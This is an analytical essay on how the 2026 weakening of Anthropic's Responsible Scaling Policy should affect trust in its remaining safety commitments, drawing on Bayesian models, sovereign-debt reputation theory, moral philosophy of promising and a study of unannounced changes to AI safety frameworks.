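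The footnote makes it more likely that Karnofsky is telling the truth, but he is saying that business needs count for something when Anthropic decides what to do about risk. An observer might reasonably trust his account more and the company's costly promises slightly less.

### Retreats that people expected

People who followed the change closely reacted very differently. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, was not angry about the weakening because it "was priced in". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy at all. By contrast, a reader of Mowshowitz's blog had "given up entirely" on taking Anthropic's statements at face value. All of them could be applying Bayes' rule to different prior beliefs. For example, someone who had thought there was only a 5% chance that Anthropic was steadfast would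 have lowered the credibility of a promise that would require sacrifice to keep from 0.23 to 0.21 after the change.

An observer may also be unsurprised because they think circumstances would lead almost any company to loosen its framework. They might put the probability at 0.85 for a steadfast company and 0.95 for a convenience-driven one. If they were 60% confident that the company was steadfast, the change would lower the credibility of its remaining promises only from 0.56 to 0.54. The distrustful observer can also truthfully say that they learned little from the change, but this one trusts the remaining promises more than twice as much. Mowshowitz has the distrustful observer in mind when he argues that an inevitable betrayal hurts less but should lead people to expect more betrayals.

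Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted the retreat in July 2024, for reasons that had little to do with anyone's character. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, quotes their warning that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that training runs cost billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing firms paying for them will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company founded out of concern for safety would have to behave like a profit maximiser to stay at the frontier. Gallagher sees the same thing at Google, OpenAI and xAI, where safety commitments gave way when they conflicted with a model launch.

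If Hermle and Leicht are right, the February change is weak evidence about whether Anthropic is steadfast. It does suggest that the pressure is stronger than the observer had assumed, so the observer should lower the 0.8 probability that a steadfast company keeps a promise that is hard to keep. If that probability is only 0.5, credibility falls to 0.38, even though the observer's opinion of Anthropic hasn't changed. The same reduction would apply to any other developer with similar investors, including one that has not yet weakened a commitment, so it is a reason to trust safety frameworks less in general and not to single out Anthropic.

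### Which promises lose credibility

*Bad News Bankers* (Indarte 2021) measures how distrust spread from one broken promise to others among the bonds that foreign governments sold in London between 1869 and 1914. The British merchant banks that underwrote these bonds had reputations to protect, so they monitored the governments and pressed them to pay. When one government defaulted, investors took it as a sign that its bank had become less willing or able to support good bonds. Indarte found that other bonds moved with the defaulting one six times as strongly if the same bank had underwritten both.

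Anthropic's leadership is the guarantor of every promise left in the company's policy, but it might be tempted to give up different promises for different reasons. Karnofsky says that in day-to-day use, the classifiers among the level 3 safeguards sometimes block legitimate requests, so customers complain and some ask for exemptions. If revenue was the deciding motive for the February change, these safeguards are a place to look for further weakening, probably through many small exemptions rather than one announcement. However, he also reports that staff who want to loosen a safeguard often ask themselves how they would explain it in the next update to a published report.

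The promise to publish Risk Reports is easy to keep as long as the news is good. But a report that described Anthropic's own models as unacceptably dangerous could alarm customers and bring in regulators, so the promise is less credible when readers need it most.

Karnofsky says Anthropic set a high threshold for compulsory external review partly because it might have regretted a lower one if it couldn't find a suitable reviewer, although he thinks the threshold should ideally be lower. Someone who believes him will worry about any promise that depends on outsiders, but has no new reason to doubt promises that only cost money.

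The time at which a promise falls due matters too. A promise in a revisable policy does its work only if it is still in the text when the moment comes and the company then obeys it:

credibility = probability that the promise survives × probability that the company obeys it if it survives

Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who conceded that staff had oversold the early commitments, makes a similar distinction. He expects the company to keep doing what its published policies require, and says it should face loud criticism if it fails. But he thinks its record looks "quite bad" on commitments that outsiders believed were permanent. Someone who agreed with him might put survival at 0.4 and obedience at 0.95, which gives a credibility of 0.38. The motive for a revision affects almost only the estimate of survival. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due within months and depends mainly on obedience,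 so the February change should have little effect on confidence in it. The motive matters more for a promise about models that may not exist for two years, because that promise has to survive every revision until then.

### From the frontier to the pause

Critics of Anthropic say that the loss of the pause commitment was the second retreat of its kind. One critic, Ruben Bloom, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier, meaning it would not build models more capable than everyone else's. He took this as a reason to worry less. Anthropic's models later reached the frontier. Bloom says the Responsible Scaling Policy then became the new reason to worry less, and that it "too has caved". If the two retreats are independent and equally strong evidence, the odds that Anthropic is steadfast fall from 1.5 to one-sixth, and the credibility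 of a costly promise falls to 0.29.

However, it is uncertain whether Anthropic made the first promise. The philosopher Robert Long describes it as an impression the company gave and benefited from, though its official position did not strictly imply it. Habryka, one of the company's harshest critics on this point, accepts that most of the evidence is private and looks ambiguous from outside. Mowshowitz had the impression himself. He thinks Anthropic must have known that people were making major life decisions because of it, and he saw no sign that anyone corrected them. Thomas says talk of not pushing the frontier did considerably more than the safety policy to recruit people who cared about safety.

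Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Anthropic did and did not give such an assurance. If it gave none, either kind of company would have built the best models it could with probability 0.9. A steadfast company would then have ended up at the frontier with probability 0.6, the average of 0.3 with the assurance and 0.9 without it, while a convenience-driven one would have done so with probability 0.9. After both retreats, the credibility of a costly promise is 0.35, compared with 0.40 after the February change alone. The alleged first retreat therefore has less than half the effect it would have if the observer were certain the assurance had been given.

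The two retreats may also have the same cause. Kaplan worries that a company that stops will "lose relevance as an innovator who understands the frontier". Even a developer that takes its promises seriously would drop both if it came to believe it could do good only at the frontier, so after the first retreat the second would not be very surprising. Counting them as independent evidence therefore overstates the case against the company's character. But the same belief threatens every future promise that would require Anthropic to fall behind, so the critics' pessimism about those promises is justified even if Anthropic is sincere.

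A list of retreats also leaves out the times Anthropic held firm. It switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, and on 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. Mowshowitz credits it with standing up to the US Department of War, and says he has more hope for a stand a company takes now than for one it says it will take later. Anthropic made sacrifices to do these things, so they are evidence of what it cares about. But none of them shows whether it would keep a promise it had come to regard as a mistake, which someone relying on a future pause would need to know.

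### The sincere company that changes its mind

The model so far leaves out the case-by-case company, which cares about safety and makes every promise sincerely, but keeps a promise only while it judges that keeping it is best. It does not act in bad faith. Its concern for safety distinguishes it from a convenience-driven company, but unlike a steadfast company, it does not treat having made a promise as a reason to keep it once another course seems better.

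Karnofsky comes close to recommending this attitude. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and not only because of its consequences. But he declines to commit Anthropic to one because he has "very low confidence" that anyone can spell out those circumstances in advance. Too much depends on the political climate and on which evidence of danger other people would accept. A badly chosen rule could oblige the company to do something very expensive that nobody thinks is good for the company or the world. Major projects he had worked on before changed almost beyond recognition, and he says he would have expected the same of this one.

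The table below divides the observer's original 60% between steadfast and case-by-case companies. A case-by-case company weakens a commitment it has come to disagree with with probability 0.9, and keeps a burdensome promise with probability 0.4. After the weakening, the observer gets good evidence that concern about safety was the deciding motive. Steadfast and case-by-case companies are each five times as likely as a convenience-driven one to produce this evidence.

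| | Before the weakening | After the weakening | After evidence of a good motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadfast | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Case-by-case | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Convenience-driven | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Credibility of a costly promise | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Evidence of a good motive raises the observer's probability that the company means well from 0.60 at the start to 0.81. But the credibility of the company's promises only returns to roughly where it was, because a case-by-case company is now the most likely explanation of what happened.

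It can be hard to tell a case-by-case company from a convenience-driven one. If staying competitive is necessary for doing good, a sincere company will often do what a greedy one would. The two behave differently when the argument about competitors does not apply. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead would therefore be a good test, but only if the company agreed that it had one.

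### Hodgson on promises between people who only want the best

Philosophers have argued about agents of this kind since D. H. Hodgson published *Consequences of Utilitarianism* in 1967. Hodgson criticized act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would have better consequences. He claimed that people who followed this principle correctly could do worse, by its own standard, than people who followed more specific moral rules. His chief examples were telling the truth and keeping promises.

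MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15 Singer, “Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?”* explains that promises are valuable because they let people make fixed plans, which works only if people expect others to keep them. Suppose Ann promises to meet Ben at noon in a society where everyone is a perfect act-utilitarian and knows that everyone else is too. She will go only if going has the best consequences, which it does only if Ben expects her and goes himself. But Ben will expect her only if he thinks she believes he expects her. Because this reasoning is circular, Ben forms no expectation, Ann has no reason to go, and the useful practice of promising disappears, even though nobody is selfish or makes a mistake.

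Peter Singer replied to Hodgson that truth-telling has a natural advantage. A question such as when the bus leaves has one true answer and many false ones, so a truthful speaker is more likely to get the listener to the right place. The handout's objection is that some questions have only two answers, such as whether there is a late train on Mondays. Singer also argued that the practice of promising is valuable, which gives an act-utilitarian a reason to support it by keeping promises. But a single broken promise does little damage to the practice, so almost any other benefit could outweigh this reason. Hodgson answered that people could build a firm habit of keeping promises only by resolving not to recalculate each time, and that to that extent they would have given up act-utilitarianism.

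The reply most relevant to safety frameworks is about what a promise means. Singer suggested that a promise can simply be a true report of a firm expectation: you intend to do something, you now believe it will be best, and you know that the other person will plan around it. According to the handout, this is probably worth less than an ordinary promise, because it amounts to little more than telling someone that you will do something if you still think it best. A practice of such statements is "more like a practice of making predictions".

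Anthropic's critics and staff argued over whether the company could still be called "committed" to a form of risk reporting. Thomas used the word, and Habryka objected that it was no longer the right term. Thomas then offered "committed to under this policy", but Mowshowitz thought even that was too strong and preferred "intending".

Anthropic does not live among perfect act-utilitarians, of course. Sumner (2010), in *Consequences of Utilitarianism*, discusses a variant of Hodgson's argument that concerns one agent, Smith, in a wider society. A lone case-by-case promiser is in a better position than Ann, because other people are used to relying on promises, and disappointing them does harm that a conscientious agent will take into account. A small calculation shows how far this helps. Let *e* be the probability that others assign to the company keeping its promise. Keeping it does some good,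 *m*, even if nobody expects it, and breaking it does harm in proportion to what people expected, *he*. The temptation to break it could turn out to be anything between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. The company keeps the promise if the temptation is smaller than *m* + *he*, which therefore equals the probability that it will. If observers understand all this, their expectation has to match that probability:

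*e* = *m* + *he*, so *e* = *m* / (1 − *h*)

With *m* at 0.2 and *h* at 0.5, the promise has a credibility of 0.4, the table's figure for a case-by-case company. Expectations have doubled the force of the existing reason. If *m* is zero, *e* is also zero and the company faces Hodgson's circle again, because expectations can only strengthen an independent reason to keep a promise.

Karnofsky says frameworks never needed ironclad commitments to work, because a company will try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it has publicly linked to safety. But that embarrassment depends on what people expected, and Anthropic lowers expectations by explaining that its commitments are open to revision. Habryka predicts that anyone who accuses the company of breaking a commitment will now hear that Karnofsky "wrote a whole post" about why it was not one. Honest disclosure is still better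 than letting people rely on a false impression, even though it weakens the company's incentive to meet its commitments.

A good motive, then, mostly restores trust in the company's judgement. That is enough for some people, such as a safety researcher who shares Anthropic's aims, thinks its leaders are well informed, and would rather they decide each case as it arises. But it is not enough for a rival developer deciding whether to hold back a model in the expectation that Anthropic will do the same. Kaplan says that if all of Anthropic's competitors are "transparently doing the right thing" on catastrophic risk, Anthropic is committed to doing at least as well. A rival relying on this commitment would have to predict how Anthropic will judge the rival's conduct, and knowing that the judgement will be sincere would help little with that.

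Even if Hodgson's argument succeeds, it may show only that people should not always live by act-utilitarianism, not that the theory is false. Parents who love their own children, for example, do more good overall than parents who weigh every child's interests equally, even though love sometimes leads them to favour their own too much. Similarly, Karnofsky could be right about each decision to revise the policy even if a company known for stubbornness would achieve more. Whether such a company would achieve more depends on how bad the rigid rules were, and Karnofsky gives serious reasons for thinking that some of Anthropic's were very bad.

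### Excusable default

Few of Anthropic's critics wanted it to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but he and Mowshowitz wanted the company to face some penalty for breaking its word. Lenders to foreign governments have long experience with broken commitments that can be justified and still penalized, because their borrowers sometimes have good reasons not to repay and no court can easily force them to.

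Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck modelled the problem in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988). In their model, a bond appears to promise a fixed payment, but both sides understand that the government will pay less if something bad happens that lenders can observe, such as a failed harvest or a war. Grossman and Van Huyck call this an excusable default. Lenders do not punish it, because they charged for the possibility in advance. Suppose lenders want 105 back on average for every 100 they lend, but the harvest fails one year in five and the government then pays only 60. They must ask for 116.25 in the other years, since 0.8 × 116.25 + 0.2 × 60 = 105.

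A government that fails to pay after a good harvest has repudiated its debt, and lenders stop lending to it. The government therefore compares what it would save by not paying with the value of being able to borrow in future. Lenders keep their loans small enough that future borrowing is worth more to the government than those savings. The model helps explain why governments tend to default in bad times, why they often pay part of what they owe, and why many can borrow again soon afterwards.

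In this model, the consequences of a default for the borrower depend on the reason for it, but only because both sides knew beforehand which reasons would count and lenders could check whether they applied. Anthropic's old escape clause came close to meeting these conditions because it specified what Anthropic would do if competitors acted in certain ways. Karnofsky considered waiting until the company had to invoke the clause before introducing the new policy. He says this would not obviously have been wrong, though he leans against it. Waiting would have looked much more like an excusable default.

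Anthropic instead changed the terms early, partly for reasons that the old text did not name. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, says that it had misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, asked when the company had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment, since people most need to rely on commitments when conditions are bad. Thomas answered that nobody had ever specified this. No version of the policy explained exactly what a commitment was, and there was no secret internal version that did. So by the model's standard, there was no shared understanding that could have excused the change in advance. That does not make the change a repudiation, since the case looks more like a loan whose two parties had never agreed on what would happen after a bad harvest.

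The threat of losing future credit may also be weaker than Grossman and Van Huyck assume. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, point out that a government that can save money whatever its past conduct gains only a temporary benefit from good relations with its bankers, which cannot support lending. Reputation can do more if the government depends on trust in many other dealings and misconduct in one damages the rest. Anthropic may be in a similar position. A young company that needed the goodwill of safety researchers to recruit may need it less once it is successful. Its reputation will then hold it to its safety promises only if customers, officials and its own staff also trust it less for breaking them.

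### How lenders tell borrowers apart

Tomz (2007) tested whether lenders draw such distinctions in *Reputation and International Cooperation*. His data cover all sovereign borrowers over three centuries, and he collected material from archives in nine countries. He used statistics, case studies and a systematic analysis of what people wrote at the time to compare his theory with rival explanations of why governments repay.

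In his theory, investors sort governments into three types. Stalwarts pay in good times and bad, fair-weather borrowers pay only in good times, and lemons may default even in good times. Investors are unsure at first which type a new borrower is, and they learn from its conduct, taking its circumstances into account. A default in a depression therefore does little harm to a fair-weather borrower's reputation, because investors expected it, but it would damage a stalwart's. A supposed fair-weather borrower that pays through a depression will improve its reputation.

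Tomz found strong support for this account. Governments' reputations rose or fell when they acted contrary to investors' expectations. He found surprisingly little sign that creditors had enforced repayment by military force, trade sanctions or joint refusals to lend. Argentina, for example, went on paying its foreign bondholders in the 1930s while most of Latin America defaulted. It paid the Americans as well as the British, and fear of losing the British market might explain only the payments to the British.

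This agrees with the Bayesian model, in which expected behaviour has little effect on a reputation and the circumstances of a default determine how much lenders learn from it. But the evidence is historical, and a government with a bad record may also have weak finances today, so lenders could be responding to the finances rather than the record. The breadth of the evidence makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

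Tomz's types also suggest a less accusatory description of Anthropic, as a fair-weather company. Such a company keeps its safety promises while competition and politics allow it to and drops them when conditions turn against it, but it need not be cynical. People who had thought Anthropic was a stalwart should revise their opinion considerably after February 2026, while people who had always thought of it as a fair-weather company have learned little. Both groups should now expect Anthropic to keep its promises most reliably when they are easiest to keep.

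### Where the comparison with debt fails

Lenders know exactly how much a government has paid, whereas Anthropic itself judges whether it has a "strong argument" that a model is safe. A government cannot redefine a missed payment as a payment, but a developer can often keep a loosely worded promise by interpreting it generously.

Lenders also choose their risk and charge for it. An employee who doubts Anthropic's promises can ask for a higher salary or work elsewhere, and an investor can offer less for the shares. Most of the people whom a dangerous model might harm have no contract with the company, so they get nothing for bearing the risk that it will change its mind. The company also has no equivalent of a rising interest rate from which to learn that their trust is falling.

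The excuses also differ, because a leading AI developer is part of the competition it cites as its reason for not pausing, whereas a government doesn't cause a drought. McInnis makes a similar point about the lack of political will to slow AI down. Karnofsky treats it as a fact that Anthropic has to work around, but McInnis thinks Anthropic's chief executive helped cause it by dismissing the idea of a pause in his essays. If that is even partly true, an outsider should accept the excuse only in part, much as a lender would be less forgiving of a government that started the war that ruined its finances.

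The most serious difference is that a government borrows repeatedly, so it has a reason to repay one loan to get the next. A company's promise to hold back a catastrophic model might face only one real test, at a moment when the company believes that winning the race will matter more than anything its critics could do to it afterwards. Concern for its reputation offers little protection then, because there may be no later test in which a good reputation would help it. Anyone relying on the promise then has to depend on what they know of the company's character, or on an outside body that can enforce the promise.

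## Telling apart an insincere promise, an abandoned promise and a misleading explanation

A withdrawn promise tells an observer little about a company's character until they know how the promise came to fail. Suppose a ferry company wins a licence by promising an island a daily boat all winter, and cancels the winter service two years later. At least four histories fit these facts:

- The company never meant to keep the promise. Its managers had already agreed to lease the boat to a cruise line after the second winter.
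- It promised recklessly. The managers hoped to run the service, but they ignored fishermen who warned them that the harbour freezes.
- It gave up a sincere promise because circumstances changed. Fuel tripled in price and the service began to lose money.
- It gave a reason it did not hold. It told the islanders that the harbour had become unsafe, when it wanted the boat for a more profitable route.

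Making a promise without meaning it and giving a false explanation for a change are both bad faith. A reckless promise is not, because the managers believed what they said, though they had no right to be so sure. A false explanation can accompany any of the other three histories. For example, an honest company embarrassed about a reckless promise may be tempted to give one.

| Case | Remaining commitments most in doubt | Evidence that would show it |
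|---|---|---|
| Never meant | Anything the same people promised in order to gain something | Documents from the time of the promise; no preparation for keeping it |
| Reckless | Promises that depend on a difficult forecast | Warnings the company ignored; no study of whether it could deliver |
| Sincere, then abandoned | Promises exposed to the same change in circumstances | Money spent on keeping the promise; a change of mind that follows the change in circumstances |
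| Misleading explanation | Promises to report honestly | Internal discussion that gives another reason; a stated reason that does not fit the change |

A misleading explanation would be especially damaging to Anthropic, because version 3.0 relies heavily on explanations. If the company misstated its reasons for changing the policy, readers would have grounds to doubt the reasons it gives in its Risk Reports for releasing a model.

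### What employees said about the old policy

Habryka gives the most detailed account of what Anthropic staff told outsiders. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says that he asked employees about the company's alleged promise not to push the frontier. They replied that the policy, unlike any vague assurance about the frontier, was an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to. He says they told him more than a dozen times that it "binds them to a mast", as Odysseus had his crew tie him up before they sailed past the Sirens.

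Most of these conversations were private, but one exchange was public. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the pause commitment and complained of "exceedingly lazy takes". After the 2026 rewrite, he said he had only been addressing whether the text was clear, not whether Anthropic might later change it. He added that he had always expected such policies to do good mainly by becoming regulation, which now looked very unlikely.

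Habryka answered with an analogy in which a user of his website worries that it might pass private messages to third parties, and he scornfully replies that the privacy policy forbids it. A week later, he changes the policy under a clause that allows him to, and shares the messages. He could say that he had only described the policy as it was at the time, but the user had wanted to know whether the messages were safe.

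Habryka's reading of the exchange is better, because the critic had asked what Anthropic would *actually* do. But the exchange is poor evidence that Hubinger was insincere. According to thezvi, Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. Someone who makes such a forecast in public probably believes in the promise.

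Karnofsky was not at Anthropic in 2023, and Habryka exempts him from the complaint. Before joining, Karnofsky wrote that such voluntary commitments could include escape clauses. He has since said he wishes the original policy had come across less as a unilateral promise.

### Who relied on the promise

The commenter aysja wrote that many people had relied on the pause commitment, including in career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who acted on it. He had mostly seen people cite Hubinger's comment. He could not recall meeting such a case himself, though he had been at the company for only about a year.

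Ó hÉigeartaigh was more specific. He asked Anthropic whether its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures at a time when governments had more appetite for regulation. He also suspected that the commitments had helped to attract investors, but could not confirm it. Drake Thomas took up each point:

- He expected that staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, although he thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example.
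- He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He regretted any part he had in this, but recalled being fairly open that he thought a unilateral pause unlikely.
- He disputed the point about regulation. The aim had been to show that if-then commitments worked, so that governments would be more likely to write them into law.
- He declined to discuss fundraising, except to note that the company's first large investment round came well before the policy.

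These answers and Thomas's admission that he and other staff had made the commitments sound too ironclad are the best evidence that the promise influenced outsiders.

Habryka says people also relied on the policy as evidence that model weights could be protected. He often told people that China would steal the weights of any powerful American model, and they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so preventing it must be possible. He thinks the policy led people to make strategic mistakes. But a commenter who had discussed the same security problem with funders and policy researchers had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy.

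The change has also affected potential recruits. In a statement in *Parv Mahajan's Shortform*, research fellows report that many of them had become much more nervous about working for Anthropic. This shows that such promises matter to potential recruits, though not that earlier recruits had relied on one. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's employees have a financial incentive not to criticise it in public. The shortage of named people who relied on the promise is therefore only weak evidence that few did. Anyone claiming that Anthropic harmed a particular person should still give the specifics Karnofsky asks for.

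### Which case fits version 3.0

There is little evidence that Anthropic never meant its promise. The company spent heavily on the level 3 safeguards, which it would have had less reason to do if the promise had been insincere. Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first version. Mowshowitz reads Karnofsky as conceding that Anthropic was always going to release its models unless doing so was obviously disastrous, but this is Mowshowitz's interpretation, and Karnofsky joined later. A document from 2023 in which Anthropic's leaders planned to drop the promise once it became inconvenient would settle the question, but nobody has produced one.

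Recklessness fits better. Staff generally understood the level 4 safeguards to include protection against hackers working for states. Habryka, who calls his security background amateur, told them this was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Employees dismissed the warning and told him to defer to the company's head of security. Karnofsky now says the measures needed to stop the best-resourced states seem incompatible with developing AI quickly in the near term. Thomas says the early versions had "huge decision-critical ambiguities you could drive a truck through".

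Karnofsky would probably call this an ordinary mistake, since he thinks the first version of most things is pretty bad. That is a fair defence of the people who drafted the policy, but a weaker one for those who told outsiders to rely on a first draft as if it were a binding promise.

The political circumstances changed after Anthropic introduced the policy. Karnofsky recalls that the prospects for strong regulation were near their peak when it was introduced, a few months after leading scientists had begun to warn the public about catastrophic risk. But the design flaws that he mainly blames for the revision were there from the beginning. Anthropic had also anticipated competition, since the policy always had an escape clause. The change in politics explains why the promise became harder to keep, but not why staff had been so confident that Anthropic would keep it.

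There is no good evidence that Anthropic gave a false explanation. Karnofsky acknowledges that his account of what changed differs from that of the company's leaders. He attributes the difference to people having understood the policy's purpose differently, and believes both accounts are honest. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denied that Anthropic was making "any kind of U-turn", and aysja thought it misleading to present the loss of the pause as the natural development of a living document. These disputes are about how to describe a public change, and neither reveals a hidden reason for it.

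According to Thomas, staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, yet that spring Anthropic published two more editions of the old policy with the pause commitment still in it. A company may discuss a change without having decided on it, and Mowshowitz says he confirmed that the board approved this one only very recently. Still, someone choosing a job at Anthropic in late 2025 would have wanted to know that its central safety promise was under review.

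If recklessness was the main fault, people should trust Anthropic's forecasts of its own conduct less, but they need not conclude that it lies. The company has also done something to correct the fault, as Karnofsky now wants it to set targets that are ambitious but achievable. Such promises are easier to believe than the old ones, although they protect the public less. The surviving promises to delay are an exception because they depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and Karnofsky describes them as a signal of intentions.

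### A price whatever the motive

The commentator 1a3orn noticed that critics of the change mostly talked about duties and broken promises, while its defenders talked about consequences. Habryka replied that both were right. He thought Anthropic should never have published the old policy, but that "if you break promises you should be held accountable". He wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but thinks it would be odd to stop because of the policy, since that would look as if the company had accidentally sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

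Mowshowitz also thinks a company that walks back a promise has to face consequences even if it had a strong reason, and that their severity depends on the circumstances. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change, which he thinks showed more integrity than quietly breaking the commitment later. He objects to Karnofsky's treating the angry reaction as further proof that rigid commitments were a bad idea, because he thinks the prospect of such anger was the only thing enforcing them.

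They argue that if a good reason cancelled the whole penalty, every company that wanted to escape a promise would look for a good reason, and intelligent people can nearly always find one. A penalty that does not depend on the reason also spares outsiders from guessing at the motive.

But a company that faces the same penalty either way may prefer to change its policy quietly, or to promise nothing in the first place. So the penalty should be smaller for an early and open withdrawal than for one that outsiders have to discover, and a company that has broken a modest promise should not end up worse off than a rival that never made one. This is compatible with what Mowshowitz says, but neither he nor Habryka explains how large the penalty should be. In practice they ask for a loss of trust, an admission of fault and a more sparing use of the word "committed".

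### Scanlon on promises, and the reply that the policy allowed revision

Scanlon's theory of promising helps to show what Anthropic might owe, and to whom. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that breaking a promise is wrong for the same kind of reason as other ways of misusing the expectations we create in people. He sets out several duties, which correspond closely to the cases above:

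- We may not manipulate people by leading them to expect something we do not intend to do. An insincere promise violates this duty.
- We must take care not to create false expectations when people would suffer a significant loss by relying on them. A reckless promise violates this one.
- If we have led someone to rely on us, intentionally or carelessly, we must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning may be enough.
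- If we deliberately assure someone who wants assurance, and both sides understand this, we must do what we said unless the other person releases us or we have a special justification.

Anthropic's defenders reply that its policy always allowed revision. This reply is strongest against the charge that Anthropic failed in its duty to do what it promised. What someone promises depends on what they led the other person to expect. A careful reader of the 2023 text could expect Anthropic to follow each version until it published another, and the company did roughly that. On this reading, the text still had value, as a shop's returns policy does even though the shop can change it next month.

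The reply works less well for people who had heard the policy compared to a mast. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", because whoever can bind can also release. Normally, only the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. If staff assured outsiders that Anthropic would stop even when stopping became painful, Anthropic could not meet those outsiders' expectations by using its own procedure to release itself.

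The revision clause does not satisfy the duties of care and warning, because telling people once that terms may change does not correct a false belief that a company's own staff keep encouraging. On Scanlon's account, Anthropic should therefore have corrected the impression earlier, even if it was free to drop the commitment and had excellent reasons for doing so. This partly supports Habryka and Mowshowitz. It implies that people who relied on the promise are owed an acknowledgement, and perhaps help in limiting their losses. It does not justify a general penalty, which would have to rest on the argument from incentives.

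### How much change goes unannounced

Developers sometimes withdraw a commitment without announcing it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with whatever each company published to explain its revisions. Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the companies.

For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the next version kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it, and also noted new ones. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision:

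- Announced: the reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's changelog stated that the consequence of reaching its "high" risk threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- Partially announced: the account pointed to the commitment or its general class, but not to the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft halved how often it would discuss improving its framework, from every six months to every twelve, and wrote only that it was "adjusting the update cadence".
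- Silent: the account gave no sign of the change. OpenAI replaced a commitment to continue enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of its twelve changelog entries mentioned this.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
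| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| All eight revisions with an account | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

Companies did not fully announce 64% of material changes, and made no identifiable announcement of 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, counting removals and relocations as weakenings.

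The broader rate is more reliable than the rate of wholly silent changes. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of wholly silent changes fell from 53% to 30%, while the broader rate barely moved. Claude models did the initial coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other human coded the changes independently. Both rates also count a minor edit the same as a major retreat.

When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in version 3.0 of its safety policy, it explained the change at length, so the most important weakening was also among the most visible. But its account, at more than 14,000 words, left out smaller changes. For example, Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document without telling readers of the policy. A redline, a copy with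 every edit marked, would have revealed both changes. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions but not for this one, its largest.

Zhu also identifies an earlier change to the pause commitment. The closest that version 2.0 came to the 2023 sentence about pausing was a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" until the safeguards were ready, and Zhu found no notice of the change. But the same version made the general promise to hold back dangerous models explicit, so it is debatable how much the change reduced protection.

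### Can silence stand in for motive?

Omissions are easier to observe than motives, but an unannounced weakening does not prove bad faith, because companies also leave strengthenings unannounced. Zhu found that companies did not fully announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap almost disappears when only wholly silent changes are counted, at 33% and 30%. In Anthropic's version 3.0, the shares not fully announced were also almost equal, although that version contained only four strengthenings.

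A company's failure to fully announce a change is only weak evidence that the change was a weakening, and even weaker evidence of why the company made it. Leaving aside new commitments, 187 of the 241 changes in revisions with an account were weakenings (78%). Among the 158 changes that the companies did not fully announce, 130 were weakenings (82%).

A changelog may leave out a weakened commitment for several innocent reasons. People who write changelogs tend to summarise a revision by theme and may not notice every commitment that changed. They may be proud of the new measures and write about those. They may consider a deleted clause obsolete, or regard a commitment as unchanged because it has moved to another document. Zhu declines to infer intent, but observes that oversight alone would not explain why weakenings are less visible than strengthenings. Both a wish to look good and sincere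 enthusiasm for the new measures would produce that pattern.

People can also dispute where a company disclosed a change. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards without keeping a 2023 promise to define level 4 first. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Lovely found that the main version history did not mention that the promise had been dropped, but later added that a redline (a marked-up copy of the policy) linked on the same page did. Anthropic also said that it had defined capability thresholds for level 4, though Lovely replied that the original promise had included detailed warning-sign tests as well. A company that wanted to hide the change would probably not have linked to the redline, but few ordinary readers would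 have found the change there.

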